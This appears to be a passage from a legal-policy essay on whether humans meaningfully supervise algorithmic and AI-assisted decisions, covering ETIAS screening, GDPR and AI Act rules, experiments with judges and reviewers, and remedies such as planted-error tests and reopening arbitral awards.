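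The unit's officer does not always have full authority, however. If the hit comes from data that another member state entered, she has to consult that state, and she has to refuse authorisation if that state gives a reasoned negative opinion. In a 2020 case on a similar rule for visas, the Court of Justice held that the refusal must name the objecting state and the specific ground for its objection, and that the applicant has to contest the substance of the objection in that state. The same approach would probably apply to ETIAS, in which case the waiter might need lawyers in two countries to challenge one refusal.

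The notice of refusal must state the ground, such as a security risk or a risk of illegal immigration, and explain how to appeal. If the only ground given is "illegal immigration risk", the waiter learns little more than the teacher who received a standard formula from Strasbourg. But unlike her, he has a right of appeal. He can also apply again, and the earlier refusal must not automatically lead to another. A new application costs €20, much less than a lawsuit abroad, though the same indicator will presumably produce the same hit.

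### Not in operation at the end of 2026

The EU adopted the ETIAS regulation in September 2018 and hoped to launch the system in 2021. After several delays, the Commission aimed for the last quarter of 2026. It then removed that target from its website and, as of 19 October, had not named a new date, according to UNIAN's *ЄС досі не визначився з датою запуску системи платного в'їзду ETIAS* (2026). UNIAN links the delay to the troubled introduction of the Entry/Exit System, the EU's new biometric register of border crossings, and to unfinished technical work on ETIAS itself. In August, Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) had described the postponement as indefinite.

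ETIAS now seems likely to launch in 2027. Kurir's *Uskoro nova pravila putovanja u Evropsku uniju!* reports that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a launch that year in a letter to the member states before their October summit. Narcity's *Les Canadiens devront payer pour voyager dans 30 pays d'Europe* cites a Polish newspaper's report that Warsaw expects the system to start between April and June. Neither date is official, and Berliner Zeitung's *EU-Reise-App* (2026), on an agreement reached on 1 December, describes ETIAS as not yet introduced.

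Applying for a travel authorisation will be voluntary for at least the first six months, and a grace period for first trips will follow. Even if the system launches in April 2027, few travellers would be turned back for lacking one before 2028. Nobody yet knows how often national units will refuse people flagged by the screening rules.

### When a score is already the decision

If the national units refused nearly all of them, an applicant could argue that the software had made the decision after all. The best support for this argument comes from a German consumer's dispute over a loan.

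SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores, which estimate how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. When she asked what the score was based on, SCHUFA told her the score and explained its method in general terms. It refused to disclose which information it had used and how it had weighted each item, because it considered this a trade secret. SCHUFA added that it only advised the banks, and that they made the decisions.

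The dispute concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. With some exceptions, the article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA argued that the article did not apply because calculating a score is not a decision, and a bank employee had made the decision.

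In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice held that calculating a person's credit score is an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse consumer loans in almost all cases when the score is too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the customer would have no right to an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, which calculated it, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how the score was calculated.

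Under the ruling, how much the human relied on the software matters much more than who signed the letter. The arbitrators in the mining case signed the award, but they relied entirely on a program for the damages figure, so by this standard the program would have decided that part. The state could not invoke the GDPR, which protects only individuals' personal data, but it could use the same reasoning to argue that the tribunal delegated its task.

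The evidence in *SCHUFA* also differs in kind from the evidence in the challenges to awards. The banks' general practice was enough, so nobody had to find out what the bank's employee was thinking when she refused this particular loan. A similar argument could work against a court that decides thousands of similar cases, if it published how often its judges followed a program's recommendation, but not against three arbitrators who sit together once.

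The test is weak because the Court of Justice gave no threshold for "strongly". A bank whose staff study every file and follow the score in 95% of cases might do worse under this test than one whose staff overrule the score at random. The passenger information units would pass easily, since their reviewers discard four matches out of five.

### What explanation the person can demand

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had found that she could not afford it. The company that ran the check, now Dun & Bradstreet Austria, relied on trade secrecy and would not explain it properly. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles a person affected by an automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025.

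The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result, in a form she can understand. Neither the algorithm itself nor a complete technical description of every step is enough. Telling her to what extent different data would have led to a different result might be enough. If the company considers some of the information secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much she may see.

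An explanation of what would have changed the result is close to what parties need to prove materiality. The waiter could learn, for instance, that he would have had no hit if he had been over 30 or had lived in Belgrade, and he would then know whether to contest the facts or the rule. The state with an unread draft in The Hague can prove that a program wrote twelve pages, but it cannot find out what the judges would have decided without them.

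The secrecy procedure is also worth copying. An annulment committee could ask to see a tribunal's drafts and software logs in private, and tell the parties only whether an arbitrator had checked the damages section. That would protect the deliberations much better than showing the logs to both sides, though many arbitrators would still object.

This right to an explanation applies only to automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22. If a national unit genuinely assesses the waiter's application, he cannot rely on the Austrian ruling and has only the reasons given in the refusal. That is acceptable if the assessment was thorough. But if an officer glanced at the file for thirty seconds, the waiter has to prove that she drew strongly on the hit before he can demand an explanation of it, and only the authorities have the figures he needs to prove this.

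### Article 14 of the AI Act and its new dates

The GDPR gives rights to people affected by a decision, whereas the EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates those who build and use AI systems. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what a system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, decide not to use it, and override or stop it.

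Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. These articles cover most of what meaningful human supervision requires, but they do not expressly guarantee overseers enough time. They also mainly concern what an overseer is able to do, so an officer who could reverse every hit but never opens a file might satisfy the wording of Article 14.

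The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric features. Nobody may act on such a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement for border control, migration, asylum and law enforcement if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, and these are the areas where a wrong match can do the most damage.

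The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The new date depends on why a system counts as high-risk. The earlier of the two new dates applies to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include systems that assess travellers' security or migration risk and tools that help judges research and apply the law.

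| Type of system | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including border control and the administration of justice | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift | 2 August 2028 |
| AI components of ETIAS and the EU's other large border and police databases, if in service before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

The last row comes from a separate transition in Article 111 of the Act as adopted in 2024. If ETIAS starts in the spring of 2027, as Warsaw expects, any AI in it will have until the end of 2030 to comply. If it starts after the beginning of August, the duties will apply from December 2027. The Commission therefore has a small incentive not to delay ETIAS again.

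The dates may not matter for the screening rules. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer how to produce its output, and its preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. If officials write the ETIAS risk indicators and the software only applies them, Article 14 may not cover them, and the same is true of the fixed criteria that the Court of Justice requires for air passengers. In that case, the waiter would be protected by the ETIAS regulation's own requirement that a person assess his application, which will apply from the first day.

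## Experiments on whether people can supervise algorithmic advice

The ETIAS regulation and Article 14 of the AI Act both assume that a competent person who checks a program's output will usually notice when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this assumption on judges, law students, recruiters and bank staff, and it holds much better for some tasks than for others.

### Green's critique

Green (2022) argued in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that legislators had assumed without evidence that people can supervise algorithms. He examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and manuals on government algorithms. Some restrict only decisions made "solely" by a machine, so having an official click "approve" is enough to comply. Others rely on the official's discretion to reject the advice. The most demanding require "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines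 it.

Green then reviewed research on people who work with automated advice. Automation bias leads people to overlook problems when the system raises no alert, or to follow wrong advice despite contradictory evidence. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges tended to err in the other direction, frequently overriding recommendations to release defendants. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

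Green also thought that a nominal human supervisor could do harm by making a flawed system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, at sentencing. The court relied on judges' freedom to disregard the score, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one anyway. Green objected that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that judges' discretion is poor protection if it does. Supervision also shifts blame from the managers who chose the program to the official who approved its output.

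The point about legitimacy applies to international courts too, since they usually answer concerns about software by pointing to a judge's signature. The empirical claim is less secure, because much of Green's evidence comes from simulated decisions, and he mentions one study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a program's errors.

### Recruiters and bankers who ignored the program

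The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, later ran a large experiment with professionals. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan.

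The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes or decided how much of a small loan to pay back. The researchers could therefore pay each professional according to how well one of the chosen applicants had done. About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received advice from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" program that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the professionals which kind of program they had.

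The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair program than the generic one, and they seldom followed either. Even when a program graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

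The advice still affected their choices. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. With the fair program this preference disappeared, and with the generic program it became a preference for men. In the Commission's summaries of the result, EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers largely ignored the advice, while EU Policy Lab (2025) warned that human oversight may perpetuate discrimination. Both are right, because a reviewer can reject most of a program's recommendations and still pick up its bias.

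The stakes were low, since participants earned about five euros each and nobody could lose a job. In interviews afterwards, some said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, so they might be more obedient at work. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that few studies of hiring have compared the fairness of human, automated and assisted decisions.

### Risk scores for judges in Wisconsin and Utah

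Two American trials tested algorithmic advice on judges deciding real cases. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risk that he will miss a court date or be arrested again. A local formula turns the score into a recommendation, such as releasing him without cash bail (money he must deposit to go free). Researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the score and the recommendation.

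*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data from Dane County, Wisconsin. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) did the same for four counties in Utah. The table adds up their figures on how often the judge and the tool disagreed.

| | Wisconsin | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,891 | 9,855 |
| Usually harsher when they disagreed | The tool | The judge |
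| Disagreement when the judge did not see the advice | 30.1% | 57.7% |
| Disagreement when the judge saw it | 24.5% | 51.7% |

In both places, the advice moved a net of about six decisions in 100 towards the tool's recommendation. Most of the disagreement with the tool was present even when the judge had not seen its recommendation, so it did not come from reviewing the tool.

The effect on accuracy is harder to measure, because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if the judge had released him. Ben-Michael and colleagues addressed this by comparing cases that were randomly assigned to come with or without the advice. The advice did not significantly change the judge's error rate, and the judge was not reliably correct when he departed from it. But the tool alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have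 caused no trouble. A language model in the judge's place also did worse.

The Wisconsin trial therefore supports keeping a human decision-maker, but it supports human supervision of the tool less strongly. Defendants benefited from the judge's view of the case rather than from the judge's skill at spotting the tool's mistakes. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found signs that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it classed as risky.

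Utah's judges decide from written files without hearing anyone, as a single judge in Strasbourg does. When the tool recommended release, they set cash bail in 72% of cases if they had seen the recommendation and in 80% if they had not. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad it is to demand bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble. The more weight Imai and colleagues give this mistake, the better the decisions made with the tool look. An experiment can show that advice changed decisions, but someone still has to judge which mistakes matter more. Arbitral awards are even harder to evaluate, because usually no later event, such as a new arrest, shows whether they were right.

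### A trial in which the advice helped

The Superior Court of Los Angeles receives up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, which are judgments against people who never responded to the claim. Its lawyers spend about four minutes reviewing each request, less than the 12 to 35 minutes estimated for a single judge in Strasbourg. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could help with this review.

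Sixty-six law students received 80 minutes of training and were randomly divided into two groups. Each student reviewed 12 real files, with at most ten minutes for each, and decided whether the creditor had met seven legal requirements. One group worked unaided, while the other saw a recommendation on each requirement, with quotations from the file that students could open and check.

The assisted students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 26% faster. Because three trained annotators had reviewed each file beforehand, the researchers knew which files were defective and could count how many defects each group caught.

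| Type of defect | Number | Caught by students alone | Caught with the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should have prevented the judgment | 11 | 73% | 82% |
| Should have reduced the amount | 18 | 61% | 94% |
| The creditor could have corrected it | 44 | 86% | 89% |

The largest improvement was from 11 defects caught to 17, so the percentages are rough. The website also marked requirements as satisfied if a student ran out of time before reaching them, which may have disadvantaged the slower, unassisted group. But the real court does worse than either group. It had rejected none of a sample of 92 requests, although six contained defects that should have prevented the judgment.

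Averaged over the seven requirements, the students alone were right about 88% of the time, the program alone about 93% and the assisted students about 94%. The students therefore added only about one percentage point to the program's accuracy, and Worledge and colleagues did not find this difference statistically significant.

The students added so little partly because they rejected correct advice. Worledge and colleagues report that the students caught most of the program's mistakes. The program got about 7 answers in 100 wrong, so fewer than 4 of those mistakes can have remained. But the assisted students still got about 6 answers in 100 wrong, so they must have overturned at least 2 correct recommendations in every 100.

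The task also suited the program, because a student who reads that the last payment was on 4 December 2022 can open the page and check the date. Finding gaps in the chain of ownership of a debt takes more reasoning, and the program did not help the students catch more of them. Both groups caught three out of six. Much of what international judges and arbitrators do is closer to finding those gaps than to checking a date, or is harder still.

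Worledge and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments with law students. In one, 59 students who drafted legal documents with GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their work barely changed. In the other, 206 students read legal complaints with AI assistance. Highlighting the important passages cut their time by 30% without a measurable loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. The result for summaries is a reason to be careful with the Strasbourg court's plan to summarise applications.

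Apparently, no one has yet published a trial of sitting judges working with a language model. The closest evidence comes from Poland, where judges marked answers that language models had written for the entrance exam of the National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) quotes their verdict on one text: "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Newer models make fewer mistakes, but a reviewer in a hurry may miss the ones that remain.

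### Training, explanations and deciding first

Training alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and even after explicit instructions to verify the system's output. Feedback looks more promising. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judging, laypeople predicted reoffending fairly well in an experiment where they were told after each case whether they had been right, and considerably worse in experiments without this feedback. The recruiters and bankers complained that nobody told them how their decisions or the program's had turned out, and international judges and arbitrators rarely find out either.

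Explanations can make supervision worse. Green describes experiments in which an explanation made people trust a wrong recommendation more. The professionals in Italy and Germany saw how much each characteristic had contributed to an applicant's grade, but this did not help them use the advice better. In the Los Angeles trial, the quotations were there to show students where to look, not to explain why the program was right. Worledge and colleagues cite other studies in which evidence that people could check reduced their reliance on wrong advice. A court that buys such a program should therefore give page references priority over explanations.

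A third idea is to make the reviewer record her own view before she sees the recommendation. This should protect her against automation bias, but it may also make her stubborn. *Man and machine* cites a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases when they saw a program's advice. If the advice is good, reviewers who rarely change their minds lose most of its value. Deciding first also takes as long as deciding alone, so a court that bought the program to save time would be reluctant to require this step.

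Even so, recording the reviewer's view before she sees the advice is probably worth doing for a sample of cases, because it shows what the advice changed. This works only if she forms that view from the file itself, since a summary by the same program would already give her part of its advice.

### Why an override rate proves little

Some European regulators treat frequent disagreement with an algorithm as a sign of real supervision. Green cites guidance from the EU's data protection authorities and the British privacy regulator that a decision may count as solely automated if the human agrees with the system too often. As in *SCHUFA*, a reviewer could pass this test by rejecting recommendations at random.

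The override rate depends on how often the tool is wrong, how often the reviewer rejects its wrong recommendations, and how often she rejects its sound ones.

override rate = (share wrong × share of those rejected) + (share sound × share of those rejected)

Suppose three reviewers each handle 1,000 recommendations to accept or refuse an application. Reviewers A and C have a tool that is right 98% of the time, and B has one that is right 80% of the time.

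| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 200 | 20 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Sound recommendations rejected | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 0 | 180 | 40 |

Reviewer A is perfect, B catches only one error in ten, and C makes things worse, but all three have the same override rate. A low override rate therefore doesn't indicate how good a reviewer is, and neither does a high one, as the discarded air passenger matches showed.

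The American trials reveal another weakness. The judges disagreed with the tool even more often when they had not seen its advice. To find out how much seeing the advice increases agreement with the tool, a court would have to withhold it from judges in a random share of cases.

### Planting known errors

A court can measure supervision more directly by giving its reviewers some recommendations it knows are wrong. It could take closed cases with an undisputed answer, such as an application that plainly arrived on time, and change the recommendation to "late". It would mix these files unmarked into the reviewers' ordinary work, count how many of the wrong recommendations they reject, and remove the files before anyone sends a decision. Airport security services similarly add images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage.

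If the reviewers catch 40 of 100 planted errors, their detection rate is 40%. The margin of error, at the usual 95% confidence level, is about 10 percentage points:

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100) ≈ 0.096

The true rate is probably between 30% and 50%. With 400 planted errors, the margin of error would shrink to about 5 percentage points. The court should also plant recommendations known to be sound, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error.

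With both results, the court can use the override rate to estimate how often the tool is wrong. Suppose that the reviewers catch 40% of planted errors, wrongly reject 1% of sound recommendations and override 3% of all recommendations in their normal work. By the formula, the tool is then wrong about 5% of the time. Of 10,000 recommendations, roughly 510 are wrong, and the reviewers miss about 310 of those and reject about 95 sound ones. The court could then decide whether some 400 wrong decisions are acceptable, and compare that number with how many its staff make without the tool.

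This calculation is accurate only if planted errors are as hard to notice as real ones. A wrong date is easy to plant and fairly easy to catch, but a summary that leaves out the one important witness is harder to plant and harder to catch. The court should report separate rates for different kinds of error. It should also plant few errors, since people look harder when they expect to find mistakes.

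Occasional planted errors may also keep reviewers alert when the tool is nearly always right. The Parliament Magazine cites a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 after its operator had grown complacent, following just under 20 minutes in autonomous mode. The article argues that the AI Act should require tests of human oversight. ZEW (2023), a German economic research institute, says nobody should rely on human oversight that fails such tests.

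### Where the test stops working

The Strasbourg court could run this test on its single judges and the Registry's lawyers. At the 2025 caseload, 100 planted files would add less than 0.4% to the single judges' work.

Planting complaints with known answers would work well for deadlines and missing documents, but badly for complaints that the Registry considers manifestly ill-founded, because experienced lawyers may disagree about the right answer. In the Los Angeles study, annotators disagreed about 3% to 12% of the files on five of the seven requirements, despite detailed written instructions. The court could plant only complaints on which several judges had independently reached the same view, so it would learn little about the difficult ones.

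The ICJ and arbitral tribunals decide too few cases for an experiment with planted errors to give a reliable result. If three arbitrators caught 4 of 10 errors planted in their drafts, their true detection rate could be between about 17% and 69%. Planting errors would also be reckless, since one that everyone missed could end up in an award that nobody can appeal. Because the deliberations are secret, only an insider could plant the errors and count how many were caught, and the institution would decide whether to publish the results.

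An arbitral institution could instead test arbitrators on practice files. That would show whether they can find a program's mistakes, but not whether they looked for them in a particular case. Even if the arbitrator in the mining case had caught nine out of ten errors in training, it would not have helped the state, because she never read the damages section.

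## Arguments for closing and for reopening decisions, and proposed review mechanisms

If the law let the state in the mining case ask a committee to cancel the award because nobody had read the damages section, the company would object, and most of its objections would be reasonable.

### What finality protects

The company may already have repaid its lenders out of the award. A boundary judgment by the ICJ affects more people. The winning state issues fishing licences and oil concessions, and people buy boats and drill wells relying on them. Reopening the case would hurt people who had nothing to do with it or with any program.

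But a court can protect those people without refusing to look at the case. It can order the company to repay the state and leave the lenders alone, or move a boundary and let existing licences run until they expire. Reliance also builds up slowly, so it counts for little eight months after an award and for a lot after ten years. Hardly anyone arranges their affairs around a rejection letter like the teacher's.

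Finality also ends disputes that would otherwise last as long as the richer side could pay its lawyers. If a committee annuls an award and a second tribunal decides the claim, the loser can allege that the second tribunal used a program too. The law could limit each side to one such challenge. The ICJ has ruled on only three applications for revision since it opened in 1946, so allowing revision on narrow grounds doesn't by itself prolong disputes, although the first successful application would probably attract more.

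Equal treatment is a less obvious reason against reopening decisions. Two states might lose on the same day because of unread drafts, but if only one hears about it from a former employee, only that state would know to apply. Refusing to help either state would be a poor way to make this fair. But the objection is serious for a court with thousands of similar cases, because the people who applied would mostly be the ones with lawyers. This suggests that the court should look for the other cases itself, much as Parliament quashed the Horizon convictions without waiting for applications.

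An allegation of AI use is also easy to make. Andrew Bell, the chief justice of New South Wales, used LaPaglia's petition against Valve as his example of how hard such an allegation is to prove. Bell (2025), in *Fabrication and Delegation*, also describes the "liar's dividend": once people know that fakes are easy to make, they can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. A losing party can similarly allege AI use in an award that the arbitrators wrote themselves, especially if they wrote it quickly or badly. Courts can discourage this by demanding specific evidence at the start and making unsuccessful challengers pay the costs. They can also require the losing party to deposit the sum awarded, so that it gains nothing from delay, but an honest challenger may not be able to afford the deposit.

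A second decision can also be wrong, which people who want to reopen decisions sometimes forget. Suppose a court has closed 10,000 cases with a program's help, and 4% of the decisions are wrong. New reviewers decide every case again. They correct 80% of the 400 wrong decisions but wrongly change 1% of the 9,600 sound ones. This removes 320 errors and adds 96, leaving 176 wrong decisions. If only 1% of the original decisions had been wrong, the same reviewers would have removed 80 errors and added 99, leaving 119 wrong decisions instead of 100.

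Reviewers who change only plainly wrong decisions will add fewer errors but also correct fewer. So the lower the original error rate, the more cautious a review should be. This is a good argument against deciding everything again, but it is weaker when a party can show that no person decided her case, since the review would then be the first human decision.

### What the losing party agreed to

A party that accepts a decision without appeal takes the risk that the decision-maker will be wrong in exchange for that person's judgment. The parties to the mining case appointed and paid three arbitrators, but none of them exercised any judgment on damages, so the state bore the risk of error without getting the judgment it had accepted that risk for.

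Finality only makes sense if there is a decision to protect. In 2023 someone asked the High Court in London to enforce a £70 million award that no arbitrator had made. Bell recounts that substantial parts of the text came from an unrelated English judgment. The judge who first saw the papers found them hard to understand but let the application through because he was not looking for fraud. An urgent application stopped the enforcement, and the court found that the award was fabricated. It is unclear whether the forger used AI. Even if the time for an appeal had passed, the supposed debtor should not have had to pay.

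The mining award falls somewhere between this forgery and an ordinary bad award, because real arbitrators signed it. Judges have always signed some pages they had not read carefully, and the law has protected those decisions too, as a defender of finality could point out. But a person had at least written those pages, usually an assistant who knew the file. If a program writes the pages and no one reads them, nobody has considered the loser's arguments.

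### Void, or valid until annulled

If the absence of a human decision is a defect, its legal consequence depends on whether it makes the decision void or voidable. A void decision never had any legal effect, while a voidable one is valid until a body with the power to annul it does so.

| | Void from the start | Valid until annulled |
|---|---|---|
| Before any ruling on the defect | The loser may ignore the decision | The loser must comply |
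| Time limit | None in principle | The one in the treaty or statute |
| Who can raise the defect | Anyone affected, in any court | Normally a party, before the body that can annul |
| Money already paid | The winner never had a right to it | The winner keeps it unless the decision falls |

The first version would help the state in the mining case, which missed the deadline for annulment. It could refuse to pay and raise the defect whenever the company tried to collect. But any state that suspected a defect in a program could do the same, and it would be judging its own case.

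States have also rejected final decisions made without any software. In 1977 an arbitral award gave Chile three islands in the Beagle Channel, at the southern tip of South America. Argentina declared the award null in January 1978, and by the end of that year the two countries were close to war. Mediation by the Pope led to a treaty that settled the dispute in 1984.

Claiming that a decision is void does not really remove time limits either. In 1912 Nicaragua contested the king of Spain's 1906 award on its border with Honduras. The ICJ held in 1960 that Nicaragua had recognised the award by its declarations and conduct, and could no longer withdraw that recognition.

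It therefore seems better to treat an unsupervised decision as valid until annulled, and to call a document void only if no authorised person adopted it, as with the forged award in London. India's Supreme Court set aside the rulings even though it called them no decision at all. This approach is hard on parties who discover the defect after the time limit for seeking annulment has passed, so its fairness depends on when that time limit starts.

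### If the machine was right

Suppose independent accountants later examine the mining award and agree with the program's discount rate. A functionalist would say that the state has lost nothing, because the law has no reason to care where an output came from if it is as good as a competent tribunal's. In *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, Meliniotis (2026) tries to answer this objection, which he associates with the legal scholars Horst Eidenmüller and Faidon Varesis. He writes about construction disputes in England and programs that decide without any human involvement.

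His argument is about responsibility: before a state uses force to collect a debt, some person must be able to say that the decision was her best judgment, and answer for it. A program can produce reasons for a decision, but it does not believe them. He draws partly on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that a hard case calls for a moral judgment, not a prediction. He does not rely on the errors programs make today, because he expects them to become more accurate than many human adjudicators.

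Meliniotis therefore sets two minimum conditions that the parties cannot waive: a responsible human author, and enough court supervision for judges to treat the result as a legal decision. Wisdom and empathy are desirable but optional. Written reasons are too, because English law lets parties agree to do without them.

He also answers the realists, who point out that human judges often decide by instinct and find their reasons afterwards. A human adjudicator has to disclose conflicts of interest, and others can challenge her, criticise her and expect her to do better next time. He adds that one widely used program would repeat the same bias everywhere it was used, but a functionalist could accept this, because it concerns how often decisions go wrong and for whom.

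The functionalist seems right about simple questions, since nobody loses anything when a program correctly counts four months. English courts already let an algorithm set the instalments when a defendant admits a debt and asks for time to pay, and a dissatisfied party can ask a judge to reconsider. Courts are also partly functionalist when they annul a decision only if the defect could have changed the outcome.

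Discount rates are different because competent valuers disagree about them. The accountants' agreement would show that the rate was defensible, but another rate might have been too, and the parties had appointed the arbitrators to choose. The state also had no appeal in which to test the program's choice, which made it more important that someone had thought about the rate beforehand.

This argument applies less clearly to the mining award, which three people signed. Meliniotis himself says a signature shows that someone has accepted responsibility for the result. He warns that arbitrators who let programs frame the issues and draft the reasons become publishers instead of authors, but he does not say that English courts would refuse to enforce their awards.

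His discussion of contracts is more useful here. Two companies might agree in advance to accept whatever a program decides, and compare this to paying interest at a rate linked to the Bank of England's. He thinks English courts should refuse to enforce such an agreement because the program would decide who is right, whereas the Bank reports a fact. But he thinks courts should enforce a settlement that the companies reach after seeing the program's answer. Similarly, an arbitrator who studies the program's figure before adopting it is like the companies that settle, while one who signs it unread has in effect agreed to accept whatever the program says.

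Meliniotis would go further and forbid arbitrators from using a program even to summarise the submissions or identify the issues. That may be too strict. Bell quotes a Singapore judge, Aidan Xu, on experiments in which a program drafts judgments for different outcomes so that the judge can look for weaknesses in his own reasoning. If the judge has already formed a view, this seems more likely to improve his reasoning than to replace it.

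### Who should have to prove it

In the Yukos case, Russia had to prove that the arbitrators had delegated their decision, while the tribunal kept the records. Putting this burden on the challenger protects finality but makes the ban on delegation very hard to enforce. Mondaq notes that the American Arbitration Association's standards on AI do not clearly explain how a party would prove misuse or what the remedy would be.

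The opposite rule would make decision-makers prove in every case that they had supervised the software. Every losing party would then ask for the proof, and the courts would spend their time examining deliberations. A rule in between seems best. The challenger would first have to produce specific evidence, such as an invented citation, a formula from another contract or a witness. The other side would then have to show that someone checked the text.

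National law sometimes shifts the burden of proof for similar reasons. In October 2026 the Law Commission of England and Wales proposed to treat software and AI as products under the law on defective products. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reports that if the evidence was exceptionally hard to obtain, courts would presume a defect unless the other side disproved it. The proposal is open for comment until 14 January 2027.

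The comparison is imperfect because the manufacturer in a product case usually has the records and also pays if it loses, while in an arbitration the arbitrators have the records but the winner loses the award. The mining company did nothing wrong and could not have made the arbitrators keep their drafts.

So missing records should count against an award only if the arbitrators had a duty to keep them, which the parties knew about from the start. Such a duty also makes the gap better evidence. Suppose that arbitrators fail to supervise the software in 10% of awards, and that records are missing in half of those. If nobody has to keep records, they might also be missing in 10% of the properly supervised awards. The chance that an award with missing records was unsupervised is then:

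(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.10) ≈ 36%

If a duty reduces the 10% to 2%, the chance rises to about 74%. These figures are invented, but they show why a court should ask for an explanation in the first situation and could draw a conclusion in the second. The arbitrators, or the institution that appointed them, should then pay for the new hearing.

### Review committees

In *AI Ethical Review Committees and the Future of Responsible AI*, Hunar instead proposes having the software examined by committees of senior arbitrators or retired judges, computer scientists, international lawyers and privacy specialists. The committees would advise on how a tribunal's use of AI had affected the parties' rights, but would not decide cases or change awards.

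A committee could review the tribunal's draft award before the tribunal issued it. The tribunal would disclose how it had used AI, and within 7 to 14 days the committee would send it a written note, for example pointing out a passage that departed from the parties' submissions. This would follow the practice of the International Chamber of Commerce in Paris, whose court already scrutinises draft awards. After an award, a different panel could write a technical report for a court hearing a challenge. The panel would rely on the award, the tribunal's disclosures, and any summaries of inputs and outputs. The court could then set aside the part with the problem, or the whole award if the problem had affected its reasoning.

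Review before the award is the better part of the plan because the arbitrators can still correct mistakes. But consulting the committee is voluntary, and an arbitrator who doesn't read her own draft is unlikely to send it to experts. The tribunal would also decide whether to show the parties the committee's note, so if the note warned that nobody had checked the discount rate, the state might never hear of it. The parties should at least receive the note with the award.

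Hunar gives LaPaglia's case as an example of a dispute that a committee could resolve after an award. This seems optimistic, since the arbitrator had disclosed nothing about using AI for the award. Without any records, a committee would have had only what everyone else had, which was the award and a story about an aviation article. Hunar acknowledges that the plan depends on disclosure, that parties could use it to delay, and that courts could ignore the committees' findings.

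### Logs and time limits

Committees and courts would both need records. A useful log would contain the program's name and version, its instructions, its output, and the times when each decision-maker opened and changed the draft. It could omit the arbitrators' messages to each other. The notice that Fikfak and Helfer propose for litigants would amount to a short summary of such a log.

A log of file access is better evidence of neglect than of care. An arbitrator who never opened the file with the damages section will find that hard to explain, but one who had it open for two hours may not have read it.

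The available remedy may also depend on when the parties learn about the program. According to Mondaq, several sets of AAA rules allow an arbitrator to be removed before the award, for example for failing to perform her duties diligently. Disclosure during the case may therefore lead to a new arbitrator, while disclosure with the award may lead only to a lawsuit.

If the arbitrators hide the program, the time limit for a challenge should start when a party discovers it. ICSID's deadline for alleging corruption already works this way. Under a similar rule for hidden software, the state in the mining case could have applied for annulment after eight months. The final cut-off, three years after the award, protects people who rely on the award, and it also means arbitrators know how long to keep their logs.

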